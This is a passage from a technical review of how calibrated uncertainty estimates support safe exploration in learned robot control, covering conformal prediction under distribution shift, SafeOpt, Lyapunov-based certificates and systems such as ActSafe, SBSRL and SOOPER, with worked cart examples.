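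Malik and colleagues also prove that, when there are finitely many states, a policy has the same value in a calibrated model as in the real environment. The value is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. The proof in their appendix defines calibration over the states and actions that the evaluated policy visits in the long run, so the result doesn't justify planning with just any calibrated model.

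Suppose all the data come from a policy that pushes gently and crashes on 1% of pushes. A model that predicts a 1% chance of a crash for every push is calibrated on these data and estimates the gentle policy's value correctly. But if hard pushes crash 30% of the time, the model greatly overestimates the value of a policy that pushes hard. A planner has to compare policies that have never been run, and the theorem does not cover those policies.

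The theorem adds little for the policy that ran. A policy's value, averaged over the states it visits in the long run, equals its average reward per step divided by one minus the discount factor. The engineer could compute that from the recorded rewards without a model. A climatological model also satisfies the theorem, although it is useless for choosing an action.

### Why the repair can expire

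Exchangeability requires the next transition to be like a random draw from the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a trained model helps choose its own test cases. It calls the result feedback covariate shift, in which the dynamics stay the same but the distribution of inputs changes depending on the earlier data. During exploration, coverage can fail for several reasons, which need different remedies.

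**The agent reaches new places.** In the example with a scale factor of 1.18, the agent spent 5% of its time near the wall. If it later spends half its time there, overall coverage drops from 96% to 77%, even though the model and the cart haven't changed. Refitting the correction after every trial, as Malik and colleagues do, helps only after the agent has been to the new places, because each trial's correction is fitted to states from earlier trials.

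**The planner favors plans whose prediction errors make them look safe.** Suppose an agent compares 20 plans that would all bring the cart to 0.95 m. The model's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 cm, which the model estimates correctly, so each plan's 95% interval has 95% coverage. The agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted position because it looks safest. On average that prediction is 5.6 cm too low, and its interval misses the true position 40% of the time. This happens even if all 20 plans stay close to the training data.

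A uniform error bound still holds after this selection because it covers every plan at once. For these 20 plans, β would have to rise from 1.96 to 3.0. Counting plans to set β does not work for a planner that searches a continuous range of actions.

**The calibration data influence how close the agent drives to the wall.** If the calibration errors happen to be small, the intervals are too narrow and the agent drives close, whereas large errors give wide intervals and it keeps away. The agent therefore approaches the wall mostly in the runs where its intervals are too narrow.

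Recalibration can also become outdated because the model itself changes. Upadhyay uses a conformal quantile to scale the disagreement among value networks, and acknowledges that the coverage guarantee holds at the time of calibration but not throughout training. That method learns from a fixed dataset. An agent that keeps collecting data has to deal with shifting inputs as well as a changing model.

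### Giving old errors new weights

If the agent's new distribution is known, the engineer can correct for it by giving each calibration error the weight

w(z) = (probability of z in the new data) / (probability of z in the calibration data)

where z is now a state and action. The new case gets a weight too. Its error is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is then the weighted quantile of all the errors.

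In the earlier log of 1,000 transitions, the 50 near the wall had the 50 largest errors, and ordinary conformal prediction covered only about 2% of new transitions there. If the agent now spends half its time near the wall, overall coverage falls to 51%. The weighted method gives each logged transition near the wall a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each of the others a weight of 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. It then picks the 46th smallest of the 50 errors near the wall, which covers about 90% of new transitions there and 95% overall.

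Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 cases to about 190, by the usual formula. If only one of the 1,000 had been near the wall and the agent now went nowhere else, the new case would carry half of the total weight and the interval would be infinite. That interval would correctly reflect the lack of data near the wall, but an agent relying on it could not treat any action as safe.

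Ordinary weights assume that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. Fannjiang and colleagues handle the dependence by swapping each recorded case in turn with the new case, refitting the model on the altered dataset, and computing how likely the agent would then have been to choose the recorded case. This gives valid coverage for one round of choices, with any model. Setting aside separate calibration data is simpler and removes the dependence, but the distribution still shifts, so the engineer still needs ordinary weights.

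Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the method to many rounds. Computing the exact weights requires considering every possible order of the data, so they use an approximation based on only the last few rounds. One experiment repeatedly sampled inputs, favouring those where a GP was most uncertain, as an exploring agent might. Over 70 rounds, coverage fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction, the one-round correction and an adaptive method, but stayed at the target with the many-round weights. In other experiments with neural networks, the weighted intervals were sometimes infinite. Limiting how strongly the agent could favour particular inputs kept them finite.

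These methods need the probability with which the agent chose each input. A planner that always takes the best-looking action gives every other action a probability of zero, so the weights are unusable unless the planner adds some randomness. The probability is also harder to determine for a dynamics model, because the agent chooses its action but not its state, which depends on the unknown f.

Treating a whole episode as one case avoids this second problem. The unknown dynamics contribute equally to the episode's probability under the new and old policies, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving only the product of the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities. But a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 14,000, so the policies have to be very similar. The 999 cases needed for 99.9% coverage also become 999 whole episodes.

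*When Environments Shift* (2026) instead widens conformal regions to allow for a difference between the real environment and a generative model of it. It predicts the movements of other agents that the planner doesn't control, so it doesn't address shifts in a robot's own dynamics data.

### Limiting how far the policy may move

Weighted intervals are valid for a policy fixed in advance, but the guarantee is lost if the agent uses them to choose its policy. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), for example, puts conformal intervals around a neural dynamics model, computes which states the system could reach, and trains a policy to keep those states safe. During training, a second network approximates the intervals so that the policy can learn from their gradients. Coverage measured before training need not hold for the final policy, because training favours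 policies whose intervals look safe. The engineer would need fresh data from the final policy to check coverage.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. They start from a policy whose average rate of violations is acceptable, and let the agent optimise a new one. The agent then acts with probabilities proportional to

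min(π_new(a | s), b × π_safe(a | s))

where π(a | s) is a policy's probability of taking action a in state s. A small b keeps the agent close to the safe policy, and a large b lets it follow the new one.

Suppose the safe policy pushes hard 1% of the time and gently otherwise, while the new policy pushes hard 50% of the time. With b = 5, the formula caps the probability of a hard push at 0.05 and leaves the probability of a gentle push at 0.50. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the agent pushes hard about 9% of the time.

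The method raises b from a very small value and reweights the safe policy's recorded violations for each candidate value. It stops before the estimated violation rate, plus an allowance for the unseen next case, exceeds the target α. It tests only actual violations, so it doesn't need a calibrated dynamics model. If a violation counts as 1 and α = 0.2, the average violation rate is proven to be at most 0.2 + 0.8ε, where ε measures how much b would change if one calibration case were different.

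In a test on three datasets, including one on robot arm motion, a GP chose which data to collect and the method held violations at the 20% target. In a harder task, designing artificial sequences that resembled biological molecules, more than 80% of the designs became invalid without the method. Some risk limits even improved the best design found, probably because the agent wasted fewer trials.

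A violation rate of 20% would be far too high for a cart beside a wall, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 cases even before any reweighting. The guarantee is an average over situations, so the violations may all occur in the same dangerous state. It also applies to exact weights, but the experiments used approximate ones because exact weights take too long to compute.

### Correcting the intervals after each miss

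Adaptive conformal inference needs no knowledge of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate used to set the interval after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − miss_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate used at step t, η is a step size, and miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t and widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. Whatever the data do, even if an adversary chooses them, the fraction of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

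(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (Tη)

With α = α₁ = 0.05 and η = 0.005, the step size they used, the bound is 191/T. After 100 steps it is above 1 and therefore uninformative. After 1,000 steps it still allows a miss rate of 24%. The bound guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after 19,100 steps, which is more than six minutes at 50 readings per second.

With these settings, the intervals could also miss 11 times in a row after a cart enters an unfamiliar region, before α_t drops below zero and the interval becomes infinite. Gibbs and Candès consider their bound approximately tight for the period just after the start, when an exploring agent has the least data. With a larger step size, the intervals adapt faster but swing between too wide and too narrow.

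*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than ordinary coverage because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A method that gave an infinite interval 95% of the time and an empty one 5% of the time would satisfy it. In weather forecasting, many later hits can make up for an early run of misses, but during exploration a crash may end the stream before that happens.

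*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) applies the adaptive approach to learned dynamics during exploration. The method approximates a GP to save computation, adjusts its uncertainty intervals using outcomes observed online, and feeds the result into a control barrier function, a constraint that limits how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe region. The intervals can adapt to errors in the approximation, but long-run coverage alone does not show that the constraint holds at every step.

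### Raising an alarm during exploration

Instead of correcting the intervals, the agent can test continually whether they still fit. A conformal test martingale does this by betting. For each new transition, it computes p, the fraction of scores at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test starts with one coin and multiplies its wealth at each step by

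1 + e(p − 0.5)

where e may be −1, 0 or 1. Choosing −1 bets on small values of p, which occur when the new errors are unusually large. As with the gambler in the GP theorem, the chance of ever reaching 100 coins on exchangeable data is at most 1%, so an alarm at that level is rarely false, however long the agent runs.

If every new error is larger than all the calibration errors, each bet multiplies the wealth by almost 1.5, and the alarm comes after 12 steps. If the errors are three times as large as before, the alarm comes after about 20 steps when the test bets on large errors from the start. At 50 readings per second, a cart moving at 1 m/s travels 40 cm in those 20 steps.

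A basic test of this kind would often interrupt exploration unnecessarily, because moving into a new region breaks exchangeability even when the model predicts well there. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore reweights the calibration data in its test on prediction errors to follow mild shifts in the inputs, and runs a second test on the inputs alone. If only the input test raises an alarm, the agent has moved somewhere the reweighting can handle. If only the error test does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as on a newly slippery floor. Inputs far outside the calibration data also trigger the error test, because no weighting can make up for missing cases. The original proofs left out an assumption, which a later version of the paper added.

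Applying the test to every step of a trajectory can also cause false alarms. Successive errors are correlated, so a run of large ones can trigger an alarm even when the model is as good as it was during calibration. Scoring whole episodes restores exchangeability if the episodes are independent, but an alarm then takes at least 12 episodes.

The 1% limit applies only to false alarms. The test may miss a failure near the wall if the agent rarely goes there, because the evidence from the few bad steps is lost over the ordinary steps in between. By the time the alarm sounds, the agent has already acted on the predictions that triggered it.

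## How does miscalibration break a safety guarantee?

An alarm that sounds after the agent has acted can't support a safety proof, which has to rule out the unsafe action beforehand. Most such proofs share one short argument:

1. A safe starting point exists. The engineer supplies a policy, or a set of actions, known to be safe.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics f stay inside the set of plausible functions throughout learning.
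3. The agent acts only in ways that are safe under every function in that set. If it finds nothing new that qualifies, it falls back on the safe starting point.
4. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the agent takes is safe.

Calibration enters the proof through premise 2, the uniform error bound. The steps after it use no statistics, because if f is in the set, anything safe for every member is safe for f. The engineer vouches for premise 1 and a computer can check premise 3, but nothing in the algorithm checks premise 2.

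The proof limits the total probability of failure to δ across every state, action and step of one machine's learning run, and it guarantees nothing about runs in which the bound fails. If 100 carts learn independently with δ = 0.01, up to one could fail on average, and the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 63%. If an assumption behind the bound is false, the probability of failure can exceed δ.

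### Two early versions of the proof

SafeOpt, the algorithm for tuning settings by trial, comes from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Here f(x) is the performance of setting x, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least h. The engineer supplies at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant L for f. After each trial, SafeOpt takes the lower end ℓ(x) of the interval for f(x) at each setting x it already considers safe. It then certifies every setting x′ for which

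ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. More than a decade later, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as common to restrict trials to regions that are safe with high probability under a GP.

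Trials in SafeOpt don't affect one another, but a moving machine starts each step where the last one ended. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, handle this with a Lyapunov function v, a quantity like energy that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step from every state with v ≤ c lowers v, the system can't leave that region and eventually settles at the goal. The computer checks, at each point x of a grid, that

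v(μ) + L_v βσ < v(x) − L_Δ τ

The left side is the highest value v could have after the step. The term L_Δ τ covers the states between grid points, where τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v. L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy.

For example, let v be the cart's distance from its target. From 0.30 m away, the model predicts that the policy will bring the cart to 0.24 m, with βσ = 0.04 m. With L_v = 1, L_f = 1.2, L_π = 0.5 and τ = 0.005 m, L_Δ is 2.8. The step passes the check because 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28 m is less than 0.30 − 2.8 × 0.005 = 0.286 m.

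Berkenkamp and colleagues explicitly assume the uniform error bound, which they call the "well-calibrated model" assumption. Under it, they prove that the region the computer certifies lies inside the true safe region after every update, with joint probability at least 1 − δ. Koller and colleagues use the same form of argument for whole planned trajectories.

### How one wrong bound spreads

A wrong bound can cause an accident only if the error is in the dangerous direction and at a state or action that affects a decision. The harm can then appear far from the error.

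Suppose SafeOpt tunes the strength of a single push from a fixed starting state, and f is the distance left between the cart and the wall. A push of 0.5 leaves 0.20 m, and each extra 0.1 of push reduces that by 0.05 m, so pushes above 0.9 hit the wall. The engineer knows L = 0.5 m per unit of push.

At a push of 0.7, the true distance left is 0.10 m. If the interval for that distance is valid, its lower end is at most 0.10 m, so SafeOpt certifies no push above 0.7 + 0.10/0.5 = 0.9, which is the true limit. If the interval wrongly runs from 0.16 to 0.24 m, SafeOpt certifies pushes up to 1.02, and a push of 1.0 hits the wall. The push of 0.7 was itself safe, but SafeOpt certified the push of 1.0 only because of the error at 0.7.

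The newly certified pushes become starting points for the next expansion. If their intervals are also too optimistic, which is likely when neighbouring errors are correlated, the supposedly safe set grows further past the true limit.

With a Lyapunov function, a wrong bound can also remove the guarantee of recovery. Suppose the step from 0.30 m takes the cart to 0.33 m from the target instead of at most 0.28 m. The cart has left the region with v ≤ 0.30, and nothing guarantees that the policy will bring it back. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this policy as the backup when exploration reaches the edge of the region, so the error undermines both the exploratory action and the backup. Koller and colleagues use a backup controller whose safe region is known in advance, but the planned route to that region still depends on the learned model's bound.

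### Why the error can be permanent

Sui and colleagues intersect each new interval with all earlier ones for the same setting, so the interval can only shrink and a certified setting stays certified. Berkenkamp and colleagues do the same with their intervals for v, and Wendl and colleagues keep only the functions that have stayed within the bounds in every episode so far. Intersecting never discards the true value or function if the bounds always hold, but a single failure excludes it permanently, regardless of later data.

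Suppose later data give a correct interval of 0.08 to 0.17 m for the push of 0.7. Its intersection with the old interval is 0.16 to 0.17 m, which is very narrow and wrong. SafeOpt chooses its next trial where the interval is widest, so it is unlikely to repeat this push and discover the mistake. Even a crash at a push of 1.0 doesn't withdraw the certificate for 1.0, because that certificate comes from the lower end of the interval at 0.7, and 0.16 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.01 m is still above zero.

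Still more data might narrow the new interval to 0.07 to 0.13 m, which doesn't overlap the old one. An empty intersection proves that at least one interval missed the true value, because otherwise both would contain it. If the assumptions hold, this happens in at most a fraction δ of runs, so with δ = 0.01 an empty intersection is strong evidence that an assumption is false. The SafeOpt pseudocode has no step for this case, and a programmer should add one that stops the machine. But a non-empty intersection doesn't prove that the intervals are correct. The intersection from 0.16 to 0.17 m excluded the true value, and two intervals with the same bias can overlap almost completely.

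*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) avoids this permanence with a variant that drops the intersection and certifies each setting from its own latest interval. New data can then cancel a wrong certificate, and the safety proof still holds because it needs only a valid bound at the time of each trial. However, the proof of full exploration no longer applies. On a moving machine, a shrinking safe set is also awkward because the agent may be in the part that has just lost its certificate.

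### How often a hand-set multiplier fails

The theorem's β is so large that programmers have usually chosen a smaller value, typically 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues measured the effects of this substitution on artificial functions with known RKHS norms.

One experiment used 100 random functions of one input between 0 and 1, each with norm 10. For each function, a GP with the correct kernel, length scale and noise level was fitted to each of 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, the function was more than 2σ from the GP's mean at some point in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets.

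The data and the check covered the same range, so the failures did not come from extrapolation. An earlier preprint by Fiedler and colleagues gave the check's range as −2 to 2, which would have included large regions without data, but the published version gives 0 to 1.

The standard deviation across the 100 functions was 3,882, larger than the average. The choice of function therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variance in whether the bound failed, and the random draw of the data accounts for the rest. For some functions the bound must have failed in most datasets, and for many others hardly ever. An engineer with one machine is dealing with a single function and doesn't know which kind it is.

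A failed bound does not always lead to an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. With β = 2 and everything else set correctly or cautiously, it tried an unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function. They chose this function because it showed many violations, arguing that a safety guarantee has to hold for every function it covers. With the determinant form of β, the true norm and δ = 0.01, SafeOpt tried no unsafe inputs in 10,000 runs on the same function. When they gave the formula a norm bound of B = 2.5 instead of 10, SafeOpt tried an unsafe input in 1,338 runs.

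The table gives their results for all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs each. Performance is the value of the final choice, as a share of the distance from the safety threshold to the function's maximum.

| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Determinant form, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
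| Determinant form, B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Determinant form, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The guarantee applies to each function separately, so an average over all of them can mislead. In the row for B = 2.5, 0.859% of runs overall were unsafe, which is under the 1% limit, but on the worst function the failure rate was more than 13 times the limit. Even a rigorous formula doesn't guarantee safety when one of its inputs is wrong.

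With the true norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although δ = 0.01 allowed up to 10,000. The valid bound was therefore much more cautious than these functions required. The functions are artificial and have only one input, so the percentages don't predict how often a real robot would fail.

### Hand-set multipliers on real robots

The main reply is that hand-set multipliers have worked in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 to tune two parameters of a quadrotor's controller on the real machine. The search range included settings certain to cause a crash, and a setting counted as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than the initial one. In 30 test flights the algorithm tried no unsafe setting and found a controller with a smooth, fast response. In a second experiment, with a different controller, the algorithm eventually tried an unsafe setting when the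 researchers removed the safety constraint, so the intervals were helping to prevent unsafe trials.

They acknowledged that a constant multiplier gives a weaker guarantee, which roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over all trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues made a similar concession in their 2017 paper on Lyapunov functions. They fixed β at 2 in a simulated pendulum experiment because the theoretical intervals were too conservative for efficient learning. This choice gives a high-probability condition only at each state separately, though the pendulum never fell in the experiment.

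With Gaussian errors, a trial at the edge of what a 2σ interval allows has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If 30 such trials are independent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 50%. The real risk is lower because most trials are not at the edge.

Thirty safe flights are also limited evidence. Even if the flights were independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per flight. Together they test a guarantee for the whole run only once. Success on one quadrotor also does not transfer easily to another, since the result depended strongly on the function in the experiments on artificial functions.

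Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge the successes but argue that they don't establish a safety guarantee. If an engineer finds a good β by trial and error, those trials can themselves be unsafe. SafeOpt is meant for problems where the constraint applies from the first trial, so β can't be tuned this way. If the engineer instead picks β from past experience, the result is a cautious search without a hard guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't at present ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on a bound on the norm.

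Whether this objection matters depends on how much damage a failure would do. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a few crashes may be tolerable in some robot learning, and recommend methods designed for those cases. It is acceptable to test several values of β on a small drone above a padded floor, but not on a machine working next to people.

### When the bound is too wide

Bounds that are too wide can stop exploration entirely. With the correct norm, 30.40% of the runs in the table never started, which Fiedler and colleagues call "getting stuck". Doubling B to 20, which is also a valid bound, raised this to 68.34%. Final performance fell from 88.75% with β = 2 to 76.69% with B = 20. LoSBO, their method based on a Lipschitz constant, reached 90.90% with no unsafe runs, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to start.

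Exploration can get stuck when β is large. In the earlier example, a push of 0.5 leaves the cart 0.20 m from the wall, and SafeOpt cannot certify a harder push until the lower end of the interval at 0.5 rises above zero. If the GP's mean is correct, βσ must fall below 0.20 m. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.20 m and repeating the push n times reduces σ to about 0.20/√n m, then n must exceed β². Five repeats are enough with β = 2, but β = 7.4 requires 55 and β = 23.7 requires 562, while each run in the table had only 20 trials.

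In the theorems of Sui and colleagues and of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the number of measurements that guarantees full exploration is also proportional to the multiplier squared times the information gain. Doubling the multiplier therefore at least quadruples that number.

Too few trials also limit how far the agent can get. Sui and colleagues define the reachable set as everything an algorithm could certify if it knew f only to within ±ε at the settings it has certified. On the track, SafeOpt can move to a harder push only while the distance left exceeds ε:

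| Remaining error ε | Hardest push it can certify |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.90 |
| 0.02 m | 0.86 |
| 0.05 m | 0.80 |
| 0.20 m | 0.50 (no progress) |

When an unsafe region separates two safe ones, an algorithm that expands step by step from one can never use the Lipschitz constant to certify the other, however accurate its model is. This isn't a fault in calibration, and a smaller β would not be a legitimate remedy.

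Overly wide bounds can indirectly make a machine less safe. If they keep a robot from moving, its engineer will be tempted to replace β with 2, but the safety proof does not hold for that value.

### Expected cost is not safety at every step

Some guarantees limit a policy's expected cost instead of ruling out every violation. Berkenkamp and colleagues draw this distinction when they compare their method with a form of policy search that prevents large policy changes and has guarantees that hold only in expectation. A proof of such a guarantee can follow the same four steps, except that steps 3 and 4 keep the expected cost below a limit, as Wendl and colleagues do.

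Suppose a constraint allows an average of at most 0.01 crashes per episode. A policy that crashes in one episode out of 100 always meets this limit. Over 500 independent episodes, it crashes five times on average and has a 0.7% chance of never crashing. A guarantee that covers every step with δ = 0.01 instead gives at least a 99% chance of getting through all 500 episodes without a crash.

The expected-cost guarantee still depends on premise 2, so it involves two separate risks. The plausible set excludes f with probability up to δ, in which case the limit may not hold. If the set contains f, the policy may still crash in up to 1% of episodes. Lowering δ reduces only the first risk.

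Miscalibration in a small region affects the guarantee on expected cost differently from the guarantee for every step. Suppose the error bound fails only in one corner of the state space, which the cart enters in 0.1% of episodes under the chosen policy. Until the cart enters that corner, it behaves as it would under some plausible function, so the real expected cost can exceed the certified one by at most 0.001. But if the cart crashes whenever it enters the corner, the chance of at least one crash in 500 episodes is 39%, and the guarantee for every step has failed. The 0.001 limit also depends on the policy staying the same. A new policy that enters the corner in half of all episodes could exceed the certified cost by 0.5.

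With Gaussian noise, even perfect knowledge of f can't rule out every crash, so a limit on expected cost is sometimes the most an engineer can ask for. Such a limit may suit a tolerable failure, such as a dropped parcel, but for an intolerable one it has to be so low that the policy is unlikely to fail even once in the machine's lifetime. If the machine will run 10,000 episodes and the engineer accepts a 1% chance of any crash, the limit on the chance of a crash in each episode is about one in a million.

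## What do safe-exploration systems do about calibration in practice?

Recent safe-exploration systems usually have a theorem that assumes a valid error bound, or something close to one. In the hardest experiments, researchers replace part of the theorem's setup, typically with a neural ensemble and a safety weight that they choose. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) had already called how to obtain a provably calibrated model an open question, and the later systems work around that question without answering it.

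ACTSAFE (Sukhija et al., 2024), SOOPER (Wendl et al.) and SBSRL (Vignola et al.) limit the expected cost of an episode. The safety filter UPSi (Frauenknecht et al.) instead tries to keep every state within the safety limits.

| System | What its theorem assumes about the model | What its hardest experiments use | What the experiments measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | A uniform error bound, from a GP with a valid norm bound B | Ensemble disagreement times a chosen weight | Reward and cost |
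| SOOPER | A uniform error bound, from a GP with a valid B | Ensemble disagreement times a chosen weight | Reward, cost and use of the fallback policy |
| SBSRL | A valid B and enough functions sampled from the GP | Five neural networks | Reward and cost |
| UPSi | No bias and no underestimated noise inside a trusted region | An ensemble, with the smoothness constants set to zero | Reward and violations, plus one test of the predicted regions |

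### ActSafe: a worst case from a few trajectories

ActSafe starts with a set of policies known to be safe. In each episode, it considers the policies it can certify as safe and runs the one whose path the model is least certain about. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to earning reward. Its theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode.

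To certify a policy, the algorithm must find the highest expected cost under any plausible f, which requires searching an infinite set of functions. The GP implementation instead simulates a limited number of trajectories and takes the one with the highest cost. It draws each next state from a Gaussian with the GP's mean and standard deviation, so it does not use the confidence multiplier β.

Fresh draws at every step also let persistent errors average out. Vignola and colleagues used 30 sampled models to match ActSafe. In the earlier example with σ = 0.01 m per step, the farthest of 30 trajectories with fresh draws overshoots by about 0.20 m on average after 100 steps, while a constant error of one σ produces an overshoot of 1.0 m.

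As and colleagues ran this version of ActSafe for ten episodes on a simulated pendulum and on a pole on a cart, and it incurred no safety cost during learning. A version that planned with only the GP's mean did incur safety costs, as did an exploration method that ignores safety. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

The theorem also bounds the number of episodes needed for exploration, and this bound is far from the ten used in the experiment. The bound grows with the fourth power of β and the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling β alone multiplies it by 16.

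For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble and adds a penalty to the cost at each step:

penalised cost = cost + weight × disagreement

A large enough weight makes the total an upper estimate of the real cost. But As and colleagues tune the weight, so nothing ensures it is large enough.

They point out that a network with random starting weights can't keep an agent safe. Violations therefore don't count during the first 200,000 of the five million training steps (200 episodes of 1,000 steps each), as if the agent were supervised. They call this phase calibrating the model, by which they mean training it on the collected data.

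After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the competing methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. In three harder versions with rare rewards, it violated the constraint only once.

### SBSRL: how many sampled models are enough?

SBSRL applies the sampling idea of Prajapat and colleagues to expected cost. It draws M functions from the GP's prior and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is low enough under all of them. A margin in the cost limit allows for the true f being up to ζ away from the nearest sampled function.

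The theorem gives the number of functions needed. For a state with D coordinates,

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), where p = exp(−D (B²/2 + φ))

Here p is a lower limit on the chance that a single draw is close enough to f. For one coordinate, the chance that a draw stays within ζ of the prior guess everywhere is exp(−φ), where φ is the small-ball exponent. The term B²/2 accounts for the distance between f and the prior guess. D multiplies both terms because a draw has to be close in all coordinates at once. Under the formula, the chance that all M draws miss, (1 − p)ᴹ, is at most δ.

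With B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the calculation is

one coordinate: p = exp(−3) = 0.0498, so M = 91

four coordinates: p = exp(−12) = 0.0000061, so M ≈ 750,000

The GP experiments used 30 samples. With that many, the formula guarantees a close sample with probability 78% in one dimension and about 0.02% in four, the number of coordinates for a pole on a cart. Doubling B from 2 to 4 raises the number of samples required in one dimension from 91 to about 37,000.

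Even 750,000 is optimistic, because φ = 1 means that more than a third of all draws stay within ζ of the prior guess, so ζ has to be large. The extra margin in the cost limit is

margin = ζ √D T² C / (noise standard deviation)

where T is the number of steps in an episode and C is the highest possible cost per step. With D = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is 200,000 ζ. Keeping it to 10 units of cost, out of a possible 100, requires ζ = 0.00005. If the prior standard deviation is 1, a draw comes that close to the prior guess at even a single input only about once in 25,000 times. So φ is at least 10.1, and M exceeds 10²¹.

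Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. They compared three sampling methods on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with five runs each. Two methods never violated the constraint. The third, which draws new functions from the updated GP in each episode, had small violations on the cart-pole task. The largest violation in each run averaged 0.0254, with a standard deviation of 0.0568, which is consistent with one run having a violation of 0.127 and the other four having none.

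The main experiments used a method that draws a new error at every step. It had no violations either, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The planner also treats the constraint as a fixed penalty, so it can choose a plan with a small predicted violation if the reward is high enough.

For harder tasks, SBSRL uses five neural networks, a version that Vignola and colleagues describe as a heuristic their theorems don't cover. An ensemble of any size may contain no network close to f. Still, the method stayed within its safety limits in all 25 runs on each of five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. On a cart task, five networks were enough to stay safe, and larger ensembles stayed further from the limit but earned slightly less reward.

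They also tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres at 60 control steps per second. Training began with 25,000 real transitions from a safe but mediocre policy, followed by 75 episodes of learning in each of three runs. The car improved on the earlier policy and kept the kinetic energy lost in collisions within its budget of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres.

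### SOOPER: falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER starts with a cautious policy and returns to it when a new action looks too risky. Before each action, it adds up the cost so far in the episode, the predicted future cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty along that predicted trajectory. If the total reaches the budget, SOOPER switches to the cautious policy.

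Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has spent 10, the predicted future cost is 12 and the penalty is 2. The total is 24, so the agent may take the action. If σ should have been three times larger, the correct penalty is 6 and the total is 28. The agent should have fallen back, but its overconfident model lets it continue.

This arrangement requires less of the model than certifying a whole new policy. The model has to predict where one new action leads and what the cautious policy would do from there, and the engineer may already have plenty of data on the cautious policy. But calibration is still necessary, because the agent uses σ to decide when to switch to the cautious policy. If it switches too late, it may be in a state from which the cautious policy can't recover.

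The theorem specifies how heavily to penalise uncertainty:

weight = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √D) × β / (noise standard deviation)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count less, and C is the larger of the highest cost per step and the kernel's highest value. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, D = 4, β = 7.4 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the weight is about 22,000. One step with σ = 0.03 would then add about 660 to the predicted cost, although the real discounted cost can never exceed 100. The agent would almost always fall back.

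The weight is adjustable. Wendl and colleagues varied it on a cart task and found that larger weights kept the agent consistently within the constraint, while smaller ones earned more reward. They say that ensemble disagreement gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. The experiments they cite for this measure reward, cost and how often the agent fell back, so they show that the whole system worked, but not that σ was the right size.

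The system met the constraint throughout learning on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It also did so when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. On a real race car with three tyres in its way, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five runs and stayed within the cost limit.

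#### Where the cautious policy comes from

Any fallback needs its own evidence of safety. SBSRL assumes a safe starting policy, which depends on B but not on how well a trained model estimates its errors.

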